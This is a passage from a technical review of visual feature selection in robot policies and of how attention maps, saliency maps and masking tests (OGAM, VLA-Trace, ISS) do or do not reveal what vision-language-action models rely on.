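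The model computes several such averages in parallel, each over its own 64-number slice of the features. Training adjusts q and both matrices to reduce the action loss, so patches that help predict the expert's action tend to get more weight.

Spatial softmax also computes a weighted average, but it averages the positions of the cells, whereas AFA averages their patch vectors. If both cups get some weight, spatial softmax outputs a point between them, and AFA outputs a blend of their patch vectors. AFA's output includes the red cup's position only to the extent that the patch vectors encode it.

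AFA can ignore a new object if its key matches the query poorly. If the object's score is 4 below the red cup's, it gets exp(−4), or about 2 per cent, of the cup's weight and hardly changes the output. But an object that never appeared in training is not guaranteed to score that low.

Tsagkas and colleagues tested 14 pretrained encoders on ten simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 25 demonstrations per task. The baseline policies received one global vector for the whole image. In scenes like those in training, AFA made little difference (66.4 per cent success against 63.1 for the global vector), and spatial softmax did slightly better than both. When the researchers randomised the lighting or replaced the tabletop with one of 30 textures, spatial softmax did worse than the global vector with 11 of the 14 encoders. AFA did best with 11 of the 14, and in many cases it tripled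 the global vector's success rate. *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that AFA outperformed spatial softmax by about 20 per cent with VC-1, an encoder pretrained for robotics.

The difference was larger on real robots, although these tests compared AFA only with the global vector. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, a small arm had to put a blue box into a tin can, with half a point for the grasp and half for the placement. On a clear table, the global-vector policy scored 87.5 per cent and the AFA policy 85.0. With up to seven everyday objects scattered around, their scores fell to 17.5 and 75.0 per cent respectively. In a task where a second robot pushed a cube into a marked outline, the AFA policy succeeded in all eight altered scenes and the global-vector policy in none.

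### Why the two studies disagree about coordinates

The pooling comparison supports spatial softmax, but the AFA experiments are evidence against it. The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues tested in familiar scenes, where Tsagkas and colleagues also found that spatial softmax performed slightly better.

The systems also differed in which parts could learn. In the pooling comparison, the encoder trained along with the policy, so the action loss could make a channel follow the cube. In the AFA experiments, the encoder was frozen. Spatial softmax, as Tsagkas and colleagues define it, has no trainable weights, so its points follow whatever the pretrained channels respond to, including the grain of a tabletop. AFA has about 1.8 million trainable parameters. The earlier paper includes a check on size, in which a larger policy network with the global vector failed to match AFA's robustness.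 But the comparison with spatial softmax is still between a trained method of selecting features and an untrained one.

The spatial softmax in these tests produced one point per feature dimension, so a vision transformer with 768 dimensions yields 1,536 numbers, too many to be a narrow bottleneck. The result counts against coordinates from frozen, general-purpose features, but it is much weaker evidence about 32 coordinates whose channels were trained on the task.

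Wang and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by training the encoder under both. With a frozen encoder, AFA's success on their tasks was close to zero. On six simulated tasks from the MimicGen benchmark, with 100 demonstrations each, AFA averaged 36.0 per cent and spatial softmax 35.7. So AFA's advantage disappears when both encoders are trained and the test scenes resemble the training scenes. It is unclear whether the advantage would return under new lighting with both encoders trained.

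### FocusPool: a query that follows the gripper

The main purpose of that comparison was to test a new method, FocusPool. Like AFA, it averages patch contents with learned weights. It takes them from an earlier stage of the network, where the grid has 10 by 10 cells instead of 3 by 3, and attaches each cell's position to its feature vector. The query also changes as the task proceeds. It starts from a learned vector z₀, which the gripper's position and opening, p, rescale and shift:

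q₀ = (1 + γ(p)) ⊙ z₀ + β(p)

Here γ and β are learned linear functions. The method then pools the image three times, using the result of each round to adjust the query for the next. Early in training, a weak extra loss pulls the weights towards the place where the gripper will next pause or change its grip. This loss fades to zero after 5,000 steps.

FocusPool averaged 52.7 per cent on the six tasks. The next-best method, a policy that first predicts a point of interest and crops the image around it, averaged 38.7 per cent. The paper reports this difference of 14 percentage points as a relative gain of 36.2 per cent. Each run's score is its best result from repeated evaluations during training, which inflates the scores of all the methods. The real-robot tests used the final version of each policy. On three tasks with 20 attempts each, FocusPool averaged 80.0 per cent, spatial softmax 51.7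 and AFA 50.0.

Finer grids did not help the other methods. Spatial softmax's success rate fell to 22 per cent when Wang and colleagues applied it to the first stage of the network, while FocusPool's stayed above 50 per cent. They attribute the drop to noisy keypoints. So PRISM's improvement on Tool Hang probably depends on combining coarse and fine coordinates, though the two papers used different tasks.

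FocusPool's weights form a heat map that shifts from one object to the next as the task proceeds. The gripper's position helps set the query, so the map can also change when the arm moves, even if the objects stay put. Removing the gripper information lowered performance by 8 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues note that policies may "shortcut through robot state" when object positions vary little. A high weight on the block next to the gripper could therefore mean that the policy has identified the block as its target, or only that the weights follow the gripper.

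In the AFA papers, Tsagkas and colleagues found that, across the vision transformers they tested, policies succeeded more often in altered scenes when more of the attention fell on the robot and the relevant objects (a correlation of 0.81). This does not establish that the attention caused the success, because better encoders could produce both more focused attention and higher success. One of the AFA heat maps also shows some attention on the robot's shadow.

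### Limiting tokens and limiting information

A policy can also keep dense features but limit how many reach the part that produces actions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, CoRP, which has 48.9 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical VLA. A pretrained vision transformer produces 256 patch vectors per camera, and 48 learned queries condense them into 48 tokens. The written instruction rescales and shifts the queries, so different instructions can extract different content from the same image.

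CoRP averaged 97.0 per cent on LIBERO when the action-producing part received 48 tokens per camera, and 83.2 per cent when it received all patch tokens. As with the four poolings, passing on everything did worse than passing on a selection. But at 768 numbers per token, 48 tokens still supply 36,864 numbers per camera, 576 times as many as 32 keypoints. Skipping the condensing step may also remove the place where the instruction guides the selection, and if so, the number of tokens alone would not explain the gap.

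The encoder mattered even more. The average fell to 78.1 per cent when the encoder started from random weights, and by 19.8 points when the pretrained encoder was frozen. Each variant was trained with only one seed, so small differences between variants mean little, but both of these drops are large.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also tried a variational information bottleneck, which limits the amount of information in the tokens instead of their number. In the usual form of this technique, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for each token, and the policy receives a random sample z from it. Training minimises

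L = L_action + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the input, q(z | x) is the distribution the encoder outputs, and p(z) is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the input. The KL term measures how far the first departs from the second. The encoder therefore pays for every bit of detail it transmits, at a price set by β.

On LIBERO-Goal, this bottleneck reduced success from 95.8 to 33.0 per cent. The tasks in this suite share a scene but have different goals, so the policy needs the instruction. Without it, CoRP succeeded in 9.2 per cent of attempts, about the rate expected from guessing among ten goals. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the information penalty suppressed the instruction-dependent selection of visual tokens.

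If they are right, this is evidence about what the policy uses as well as how well it performs. In CoRP's standard design, the instruction also reaches the action-producing part directly, as text tokens, but that would not have been enough to make up for the loss. Zhang and colleagues' route-blocking experiment on π0.5 supports this reading, since the arm never reached the moved object once the instruction could no longer act through the image tokens. A simpler possible cause is that the random sampling blurs the object positions the arm needs for any task. In that case, losses should be similar on tasks where the scene alone makes the goal clear, whereas a failure of instruction-dependent selection would mainly affect tasks like those in LIBERO-Goal.

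### Hand-picked points on real robots

In *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest real-world test of keypoints, with more than 2,000 rollouts on two robots. For each type of object, a person marks three to six points, such as the heel of a shoe, on a single reference image. A pretrained vision model finds the matching points in every new image, and a depth camera converts them to 3D positions. A diffusion policy then receives these positions and the state of the robot's hand.

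The five tasks were placing a shoe, placing a mug, placing a computer mouse, picking up a pen and pouring from a bottle. Each had 50 demonstrations with two different objects. For each task, the researchers ran ten attempts in familiar conditions, ten with unseen objects, and ten with added distractors and a different surface colour. The table shows success over all five tasks.

| Policy input | Familiar | Unseen objects | Changed scene | Overall |
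|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints (matched in each image) | 88% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour image | 74% | 56% | 10% | 47% |
| Depth map and object mask (S²-diffusion) | 80% | 74% | 66% | 73% |

The keypoint policy's advantage over the colour-image policy comes mostly from the changed scenes. Some of the rest may come from the choice of baseline. Lips and colleagues used average pooling in the colour-image policy instead of the usual spatial softmax. In the simulated comparison of four poolings, a diffusion policy scored 18.8 points lower with average pooling than with spatial softmax. The keypoint policy also had measured depth, which the colour-image policy lacked.

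The third policy, S²-diffusion, uses pretrained models to convert the image into an estimated depth map and a mask of the relevant objects. Although these inputs are dense images, the policy succeeded in 110 of 150 attempts, compared with 113 for the keypoint policy. Like keypoints, they leave out most of the surface colour and background before training. This filtering is a more plausible reason for the robustness of both policies than the coordinate format, which only the keypoint policy uses.

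The keypoint policies also failed in ways that reflect how they obtain their points. With unseen shoes, they succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with each of three extraction methods, while S²-diffusion succeeded in 9. In the pouring task, a version that first detects each object and then matches points inside its outline succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with 24 for a version that tracks the points after the first image. Lips and colleagues warn that a false or missed detection can badly distort the extracted points. The matching models also work poorly when objects are rotated far from their usual orientation, so the demonstrations kept most objects within 30 degrees of a standard pose.

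### From success rates to use

Most of these experiments change the design, retrain the policy and count successes. A higher count means the design made the task easier to learn from the available demonstrations. The four-pooling table, the FocusPool results and CoRP's 97.0 against 83.2 per cent are all evidence of this kind, and none of them shows which point or patch determined where the arm went.

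Success is stronger evidence that a policy uses an input when the object's position is unpredictable and only that input can reveal it. In the pouring task, the bottle and cup could be anywhere in the workspace, and the arm's own readings contain no information about their positions. The tracked keypoints were the policy's only visual input, so it must have used them to succeed in 24 of 30 attempts, though it could have ignored most of the individual points. The same reasoning applies to spatial softmax on any task where a memorised motion would fail, but its points have no fixed meaning, so success shows only that the policy uses the 64 numbers as a whole.

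The tests with changed scenes are interventions on a trained policy's input. Scattered objects reduced the global-vector policy's success rate from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent, so its actions must depend on image features that those objects affect. The AFA policy's success rate in the same scenes was 75.0 per cent, which shows that it is much less sensitive to the objects. It must still have used the images to locate the box, because the box's starting position varied along an arc and a policy that ignored its cameras would rarely have found it. The success rate does not show which features of the box the AFA policy used.

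Shuffling the channels and adding the variational bottleneck both alter the intermediate representation, but they were applied during training, so the policy could adapt to them. Neither can replace editing the coordinates of a trained policy.

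## Attention maps and saliency maps

A heat map can be drawn without retraining the policy or changing the scene. Its colours show attention weights in an attention map and influence on the predicted action in a saliency map. Both maps look easy to read, since a highlighted red cup seems to show that the policy is looking at the cup.

### How the maps are made

An attention head computes its weights from queries and keys, as AFA does, but here the query comes from an action token, which can also attend to text tokens. A raw attention map colours each patch p by its weight, a_p. The map leaves out the values, which are the transformed patch vectors that the head averages, so a patch with a large weight and a value near zero appears bright but adds almost nothing to the output.

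A VLA produces a separate attention map for each layer, head and action token, so showing its attention in one picture requires combining many maps. *ATA* (2026) averages all heads at one layer. *DTP* (2026) computes a weighted sum over all layers, separately for each action token. Averaging can hide the head that matters. Suppose one head out of eight puts a weight of 0.6 on the red cup and none on the gripper, while the other seven do the reverse. The average is 0.075 for the cup and 0.525 for the gripper, even if the first head alone determines where the arm goes.

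Gradient saliency instead starts from the predicted action. The researcher picks one number y from it, such as the sideways shift of the hand, and computes the size of ∂y/∂I_p, where I_p stands for the pixels of patch p. A large value means a slight change to those pixels would change the movement. The gradient doesn't measure the effect of a large change. Removing the red cup may send the arm elsewhere even if brightening it a little leaves y unchanged.

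Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, combines a network's internal responses with gradients. A common way to apply the idea to attention is

r_p = Σ_h max(0, a_hp · ∂y/∂a_hp)

where h runs over the heads. If a corner of the table has a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.01, it scores 0.003. If the red cup has a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 2, it scores 0.1. The raw map would glow in the corner and the weighted map on the cup. The weighted map comes closer to showing use, but it is still an estimate for small changes at the chosen layer. The max also discards negative products, so a blue cup that makes the arm swerve the other way could vanish from the picture.

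### Older warnings about saliency

Researchers had found problems with such maps before VLAs existed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, which should greatly change any map that reflects what the network has learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but some other popular methods still outlined objects, much as an edge detector would. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still mislead.

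Researchers had used saliency maps to explain what agents that play Atari games were doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) turned such explanations into predictions, tested them by changing the state of the game, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

Papers on robot policies still sometimes skip the second step. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents heat maps in which wall tiles and countertops receive little attention as demonstrating "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". But low attention to a wall that is always there is poor evidence that the policy would ignore a new object on the table. Testing this requires adding the object and counting how often the policy still succeeds.

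### Patches that glow in every picture

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) plotted the raw attention of a policy based on π0.5 while debugging it. The same few cells received high attention in all three cameras and in every frame, and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9 per cent of all image attention. The team traced this to the pretrained image encoder, which adds a position vector to each patch. A few of these vectors were abnormally long. One had a length of 313, while the mean was 22.

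Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so a head that needs nothing from the image still has to put its weight somewhere. Larchenko and colleagues added learnable tokens without image content, called registers, to absorb the surplus. The registers did not take over this role by themselves, so the team paused training, copied the hottest cells' position vectors into them, and gave each of those cells the average vector of its neighbours. The maps then followed objects and grippers. The team has no evidence that the policy succeeds more often as a result. (Their published before-and-after maps also show different tasks and use different colour scales.)

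General vision-language models have the same problem. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a few image tokens receive much of the attention regardless of the question. Removing these sinks leaves the model's behaviour intact, and the most-attended patch then often falls on the object the question is about. The paper concludes that the map then shows where the model looks. This goes further than the evidence, because the model behaves the same with both maps, so its behaviour can't show which is right.

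Not every attention sink can safely be dismissed as noise. The registers in *RetoVLA* (2025) receive high attention in both successful and failed runs, yet replacing them with random noise significantly lowers the success rate. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines the first and last action tokens in π0.5, which other action tokens attend to heavily because of their position in the sequence. It finds that the values of these two tokens are not inert, so attention to them affects the model's computation.

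### The choice of layer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, drew Grad-CAM maps for different layers of OpenVLA, π0 and their own model. The highlighted patches were mostly on the robot arm and the object it was handling in shallow layers, but were more spread out and shifted to less relevant regions in deeper layers.

Luo and colleagues then tested this by zeroing the tokens for the arm, the object and the area between them, one layer at a time. Zeroing them in an early layer greatly increased the error in the predicted action, but in the deepest layers, even zeroing all of them made little difference. This result agrees with the maps, and they conclude that deep layers underuse visual information. A less worrying explanation is that other tokens may already contain the object's position by that depth. Sensitivity should also fall with depth in almost any transformer,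 because zeroing a token early affects every later layer, while zeroing it at the end affects only the last step.

*SAGE* (2026) reports a different pattern in general vision-language models. The highlighted regions change with the prompt mainly in the middle layers, while early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt. A published map from a single layer is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains the choice of layer.

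### OGAM: from patches to objects to warnings

To support a claim about the red cup, a heat map has to be matched with the cup's outline. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM* (Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring), do this at every moment t when the policy computes new actions. They start from attention weighted by its influence on the action, in the spirit of Grad-CAM, and scale it to add up to 1 over all patches. The share of object o is

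s_o(t) = Σ_p a_p(t) · c_p,o(t)

where c_p,o is the fraction of patch p that the object's outline covers. If the red cup fully covers two patches with weights 0.10 and 0.08, and half of a third with weight 0.04, its share is 0.20. Size matters here, because perfectly even attention would give each object a share equal to its area in the image.

OGAM then groups the shares by the role each object plays in the instruction. For the cup task, one channel holds the combined share of the red cup and the plate, one that of the strongest competitor (perhaps the blue cup), one that of all remaining objects, and one that of the gripper. It compares how these channels change over time with how they changed in a successful run, using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that pass through the same phases at different speeds. One measure tracks whether the run so far resembles the beginning of the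 successful one, and the other tracks whether the whole successful sequence has appeared yet. If either measure stays beyond its threshold for three seconds, OGAM stops the robot. The thresholds come from successful runs only, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

Darwish and colleagues tested four VLAs on LIBERO-Goal, giving each model 130 reworded instructions and keeping the scene fixed. Every run lasted at most 20 seconds. The last column shows how many failures the same stopping rule detected when applied to the robot's actions instead of attention.

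| Policy | Failures detected | Successes stopped | Median stop | Detected from actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 80% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 100% |

These results are good for a warning system that never trained on failures, but they are weaker evidence that attention explains the failures. Across all four policies, attention caught 106 of 118 failures and the actions alone caught about 96. OpenVLA accounted for nearly all of the difference. Much of the warning can therefore be obtained from the arm's movements, and attention may partly follow the arm. The share of attention on the named objects, used alone, detected between 40 and 82 per cent of failures. None of the ablations uses unweighted attention, so it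 is unclear how much the gradient weighting contributes.

In most of the failures that OGAM did not detect, the policy attended to the right object and then physically missed it. A map can therefore show the correct target without indicating that the grasp will fail.

In a separate test, Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 instructions with new combinations of actions and objects. It followed none of them, and in 43 cases it performed or visibly attempted a task from its training. In the 23 runs where the robot engaged the relevant named object, that object's median share of early attention was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other runs. Attention predicted which object the robot would approach, even though it didn't follow the instructions.

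### VLA-Trace: maps compared with interventions

Shi, Ren and colleagues (*VLA-Trace*, 2026) measured attention maps and then intervened on the same kinds of policy. They averaged the attention of all action tokens in π0.5 and OpenVLA during LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, most with two steps. They kept the tenth of patches with the most attention and measured how much these overlapped with an outline from the simulator, dividing the number of patches in both areas by the number in either.

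For π0.5, the overlap was 0.223 with the robot and the relevant objects together, and 0.138 with the objects alone. Shi and colleagues infer that attention goes to the wider area where robot and object interact. Part of the gap may be due to the difference in size. If the image has 256 patches, the top tenth is 26, and an object that covers 5 patches can reach an overlap of at most 5/26, or 0.19, even if the map highlights all of it. Highlighting 26 patches at random would give an expected overlap of about 0.02 with that object and about 0.07 with a robot and object that together cover 40 patches. The low score for objects is therefore compatible with quite accurate attention, and the score for the larger area is higher partly because of its size.

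The maps did change sensibly over time. When the task was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot. OpenVLA's maps looked sharper than those of π0.5. Its most-attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for π0.5.

Shi and colleagues used attention knockout to find out what the policies depended on. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They ran 200 attempts per suite. The table shows success rates in per cent.

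| Policy | Blocked connections | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Action to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text, and action to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
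| OpenVLA | Action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Action to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 clearly depends on reading the image while it generates actions. Blocking this at only the most vulnerable layer was enough to reduce LIBERO-10 success to 4 per cent, so a map from some other layer could miss the step that matters most.

Its dependence on text is harder to judge because the blocked text includes an opening marker and a line break as well as the instruction. Blocking all of the text left a success rate of 39.0 per cent on LIBERO-10, blocking only the instruction left 86.0 per cent, and blocking only the other two tokens left 57.5 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from blocking the two tokens with no meaning rather than the instruction. These tokens may serve as attention sinks for the action tokens.

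On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but success recovered to 71.5 per cent when the action tokens' access to the text was blocked as well. If the policy had needed the exchange, blocking a second route could not have restored success. More likely, text tokens that had never received image information disrupted the action tokens. The fall to zero would then reflect that disruption rather than a need for the exchange, and the same caveat applies to the route-blocking test by Zhang and colleagues.

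With both cuts in place, the instruction cannot affect the action. π0.5 still succeeded in about 70 per cent of attempts on LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene gives no clue to the task, its success rate fell to 10.5 per cent, close to CoRP's result without an instruction. On the other suites, the policy can apparently often infer the task from the scene.

OpenVLA shows why a sharp attention map can mislead. Its attention peaks on the robot or the objects far more reliably than that of π0.5, yet it still succeeded in 44.0 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial attempts when its action tokens could not attend to the image. OpenVLA's prompt comes after the image, so the prompt tokens can carry visual information to the action tokens. A map of attention from action tokens to image patches leaves out this route. The zero success rates when the action tokens could not attend to the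 text fit this explanation, but that test blocked the whole prompt template along with the instruction.

Shi and colleagues also hid parts of the camera image by filling them either with a background colour, which largely erases them, or with black, which can leave a silhouette. The table gives the average loss in percentage points over the four suites, with background fill first and black second.

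| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target objects | 76.5 / 45.9 | 47.8 / 16.3 | 60.3 / 47.3 |
| Gripper | 52.9 / 6.7 | 52.3 / 8.7 | 3.1 / 1.6 |
| Robot without gripper | 7.0 / 4.9 | 46.5 / 47.8 | 5.0 / 4.4 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 / 14.5 | 69.4 / 66.0 | 18.4 / 8.8 |

(These runs had different baselines. π0.5 started from 75.0 per cent on LIBERO-10 here, against 93.5 in the knockout tests.)

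Erasing the gripper lowers π0.5's score by 52.9 points, while blackening it lowers the score by 6.7. The policy seems to depend much more on the gripper's position and outline than on its surface appearance. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned to output continuous actions, performs nearly as well with the gripper hidden. OpenVLA almost never succeeds when the whole robot is hidden, whether it is erased or blackened.

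The masks partly confirm the maps, because both π0.5 and OpenVLA attend to the robot and the objects and fail when these are erased. But the overlap scores don't predict how much the objects matter. OpenVLA's attention overlaps slightly more with the objects than π0.5's (0.150 against 0.138), yet erasing them lowers π0.5's performance far more. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5's attention also spreads over background that the paper's intervention-based score ranks as less important.

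### Training the map: GuidedVLA

If attention doesn't reliably fall on the objects a policy needs, engineers can train it to. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, added a second attention branch to π0 and assigned some of its heads to named factors. The object heads learn to look at the target, the skill heads learn to recognise the current phase of the task, and the depth heads can read only features from a depth model. For the object heads, let P_p be their average attention to patch p, and let M_p be the part of the patch that belongs to the object to grasp or its destination. Training adds the loss

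L_object = −log Σ_p P_p M_p

which is zero when all the attention falls on these regions. The new branch joins the original one through a learned matrix Z that starts at zero:

output = main branch + Z · guided branch

The share of attention on the object region rose, as intended, from 8.1 per cent in π0 to 84.0 per cent. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including camera angle and lighting, the success rate rose from 68.2 per cent to 73.4 per cent with the object heads alone and to 75.4 per cent with all three kinds of heads. On two real robots with distracting objects added, the full model succeeded in 81 of 120 attempts, compared with 53 for the original policy.

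Jia and colleagues come closest to testing whether the arm goes to the cup because the object heads attend to it. They trained policies whose object heads had to place a fixed share of their attention on the relevant regions. As the required share rose from 25 to 100 per cent, success on scenes with altered layouts rose steadily from 61.3 to 74.6 per cent (the figure's caption gives 77.4), which supports a causal role for the heads' attention.

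However, the paper also reports that the original π0, by the same measure, places 26.5 per cent of its attention on these regions and succeeds in 69.6 per cent of altered layouts. The policy trained to a 25 per cent share does much worse. Forcing attention away from the objects may have harmed that policy, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of attending to them. The networks were also trained separately, so the extra loss may have improved other parts of the policy.

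The architecture allows this because the main branch still reads the whole image without supervision, and Z can learn to give the object heads little influence. Even a head with all its attention on the red cup's patches may receive information about the blue cup, because earlier layers have mixed information between patches. With only the skill heads, the policy reached 72.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, and with only the depth heads, 71.7 per cent. Both scores are close to the result with the object heads, so much of the gain doesn't require supervised attention to objects. Jia and colleagues argue that extra capacity or supervision doesn't fully explain the gain, since training all heads on all three factors did worse than giving each factor its own heads. That result supports training specialised heads, but it doesn't establish that the object heads determine which object the policy targets.

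A more direct test would adapt the keypoint swap from the cup example, forcing the trained policy's object heads to attend to the blue cup while leaving the image and instruction unchanged. If the arm still reaches for the red cup, the heads have learned to mark the target object, but their attention does not control where the arm goes.

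## Masking the image and changing the objects in it

Forcing an attention head onto the blue cup requires access to the network's internals. An experimenter can also test the policy without that access, by changing the camera image or the physical scene and recording how the policy's actions change. If hiding the red cup alters the predicted movement, the hidden pixels influenced it. The hard part is choosing what to replace them with, because the policy responds to the replacement as well as to the cup's absence.

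### Scoring image regions with random masks

*Embodied Interpretability* introduces the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which adapts a masking method for image classifiers to robot actions.

1. The policy computes an action a* from the intact image.
2. A program draws N = 100 random masks on a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell keeps the original image with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise shows a blurred copy.
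3. The policy computes an action a_k for each masked image, and the program records the squared change δ_k = ‖a_k − a*‖².
4. Each cell's score is the sum of the changes over all masks that hid it, divided by the number of masks expected to hide it:

S_i = Σ_k (1 − m_ki) δ_k / (N(1 − p))

Here m_ki is 1 if mask k shows cell i and 0 if the mask hides it. Scoring one image takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for computing one action, so the method suits recorded runs better than live control.

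Hiding many cells at once can reveal dependencies that hiding one at a time misses. If the policy can locate the red cup from either the cup itself or its shadow, hiding only one of them may change nothing, but some random masks will hide both.

The squared change stands in for the difference between two probability distributions over actions. If both are Gaussian with the same fixed spread σ, their KL divergence is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean actions, so the squared change is proportional to the KL divergence. The paper acknowledges that this approximation fails when there are several good ways to act. If a mask makes the arm pass the blue cup on the left instead of the right, δ is large even though both paths are equally good. Because π0.5 starts each action from random noise, part of δ is random variation unless every mask uses the same noise.

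### Why a wall that the policy ignores gets a high score

This example uses made-up numbers to show what the score measures. Suppose hiding the red cup adds 0.50 to the squared change in the action, the gripper adds 0.30, the plate adds 0.02, and the wall adds nothing. Squared changes add up like this only in special cases, such as when the regions shift the action in perpendicular directions. Four regions allow 16 masks. With a keep probability of 0.5, all 16 are equally likely, and we use each once.

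| Region | Added change | Average change when hidden (ISS) | Average change when visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Gripper | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Plate | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

The cup's score, for example, is its own effect plus half of the other three, or 0.50 + (0.30 + 0.02 + 0) / 2 = 0.66. The wall scores 0.41 because half of the masks that hide it also hide the cup, and half also hide the gripper. On a heat map, the wall would appear more than half as bright as the cup. Only the difference between the hidden and visible averages recovers the true effects.

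The paper notes that subtracting a constant wouldn't change the order of the scores, and recommends using them only for ranking. The order in the table is correct, but at the paper's keep probability of 0.3, the four scores are even closer together, at 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.57.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To turn the map into a single number, the researchers divide the image into three kinds of region. The first is the robot, the second is the task's objects and the surfaces that support them, and everything else is "nuisance", such as walls, reflections and objects that play no part in the task. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring part of the map, H_k, that falls on nuisance:

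nmr@k = |H_k ∩ nuisance| / |H_k|

The paper describes this quantity in more than one way. In the formal definition, H_k is the set of tokens that make up the top k per cent of the total score. The experiments with ISS use the highest-ranking pixels instead. According to an appendix, the quantity for the attention maps used as a comparison is the share of the total score that lies on nuisance.

A ratio based on the total score would be misleading for ISS. In the example, the wall has 0.41 of a total of 2.05, or 20 per cent, although the policy ignores it. The distortion grows with the size of the background. Suppose the cup, gripper and plate each fill one cell of the 7-by-7 grid and the policy ignores the other 46. At a keep probability of 0.3, those 46 cells would hold 93 per cent of the total score, so the ratio would mostly measure how much of the image is background. Subtracting each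 cell's average when visible would reduce the ignored cells' expected share to zero.

Ranking avoids this bias but is still affected by chance. In the same 49-cell example, with 100 masks, each background cell's score has a random error of about 0.04, so the highest-scoring of the 46 background cells would typically score about as high as the gripper.

The three categories can also be misleading. The tabletop counts as a supporting surface, so a policy that depends on the grain of the wood can have a low ratio. The blue cup might count as nuisance, even though a good policy should respond to it when it is in the way.

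### How well the ratio predicts success

The researchers tested the ratio on AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark with 18 training tasks and 23 new ones. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of the training tasks. It succeeded in 59.1 per cent of attempts at those tasks, in 28.7 per cent at the 13 new tasks with objects or motions similar to those in training, and in 17.0 per cent at the ten new tasks without them. Across all 41 tasks, nmr@10 and the success rate had a correlation of −0.77, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where more of the top-scoring tenth of the image was nuisance.

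The relationship is fairly strong, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. The plot has 205 points because the researchers ran each task with five random seeds. On 13 of the 18 training tasks, all five seeds gave the same success rate, so there are closer to 41 independent observations. The researchers also tried five values of k and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.

The correlation is also across tasks rather than policies. A task with small objects may leave more background among the top-scoring pixels and also demand more precise movements, in which case object size would explain both numbers. Novelty alone doesn't determine success here. The policy never succeeded at three of its training tasks, including putting a ring on a peg, but it pulled a USB stick out of a computer, a new task, in 98.4 per cent of attempts. Testing whether the ratio measures a policy's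 ability to generalize would require comparing several policies on the same tasks.

The ratio also depends on the camera. At one moment of a jar-closing task, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 in the wrist camera's image and from 0.24 to 0.56 in the front camera's, depending on how the researchers disturbed the image. The policy uses both images to choose one action, so a low ratio in a single view is weak evidence about the policy as a whole.

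### The comparison with attention

To compare ISS with attention, the researchers altered only the nuisance regions in images from 1,000 episodes. They added texture, warped the regions, or hid random patches of them. A faithful map should change more when the policy's action changes more. The correlation between the change in the map and the change in the action was 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS in the three tests, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention.

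ISS has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it is calculated from changes in the action, and the patch test uses the same kind of random blurred mask as ISS. The attention maps come from the last layer of the image encoder, where image patches attend to one another before the instruction enters. The result therefore doesn't show how ISS compares with maps of what the action tokens attend to.

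### Masked images are strange images

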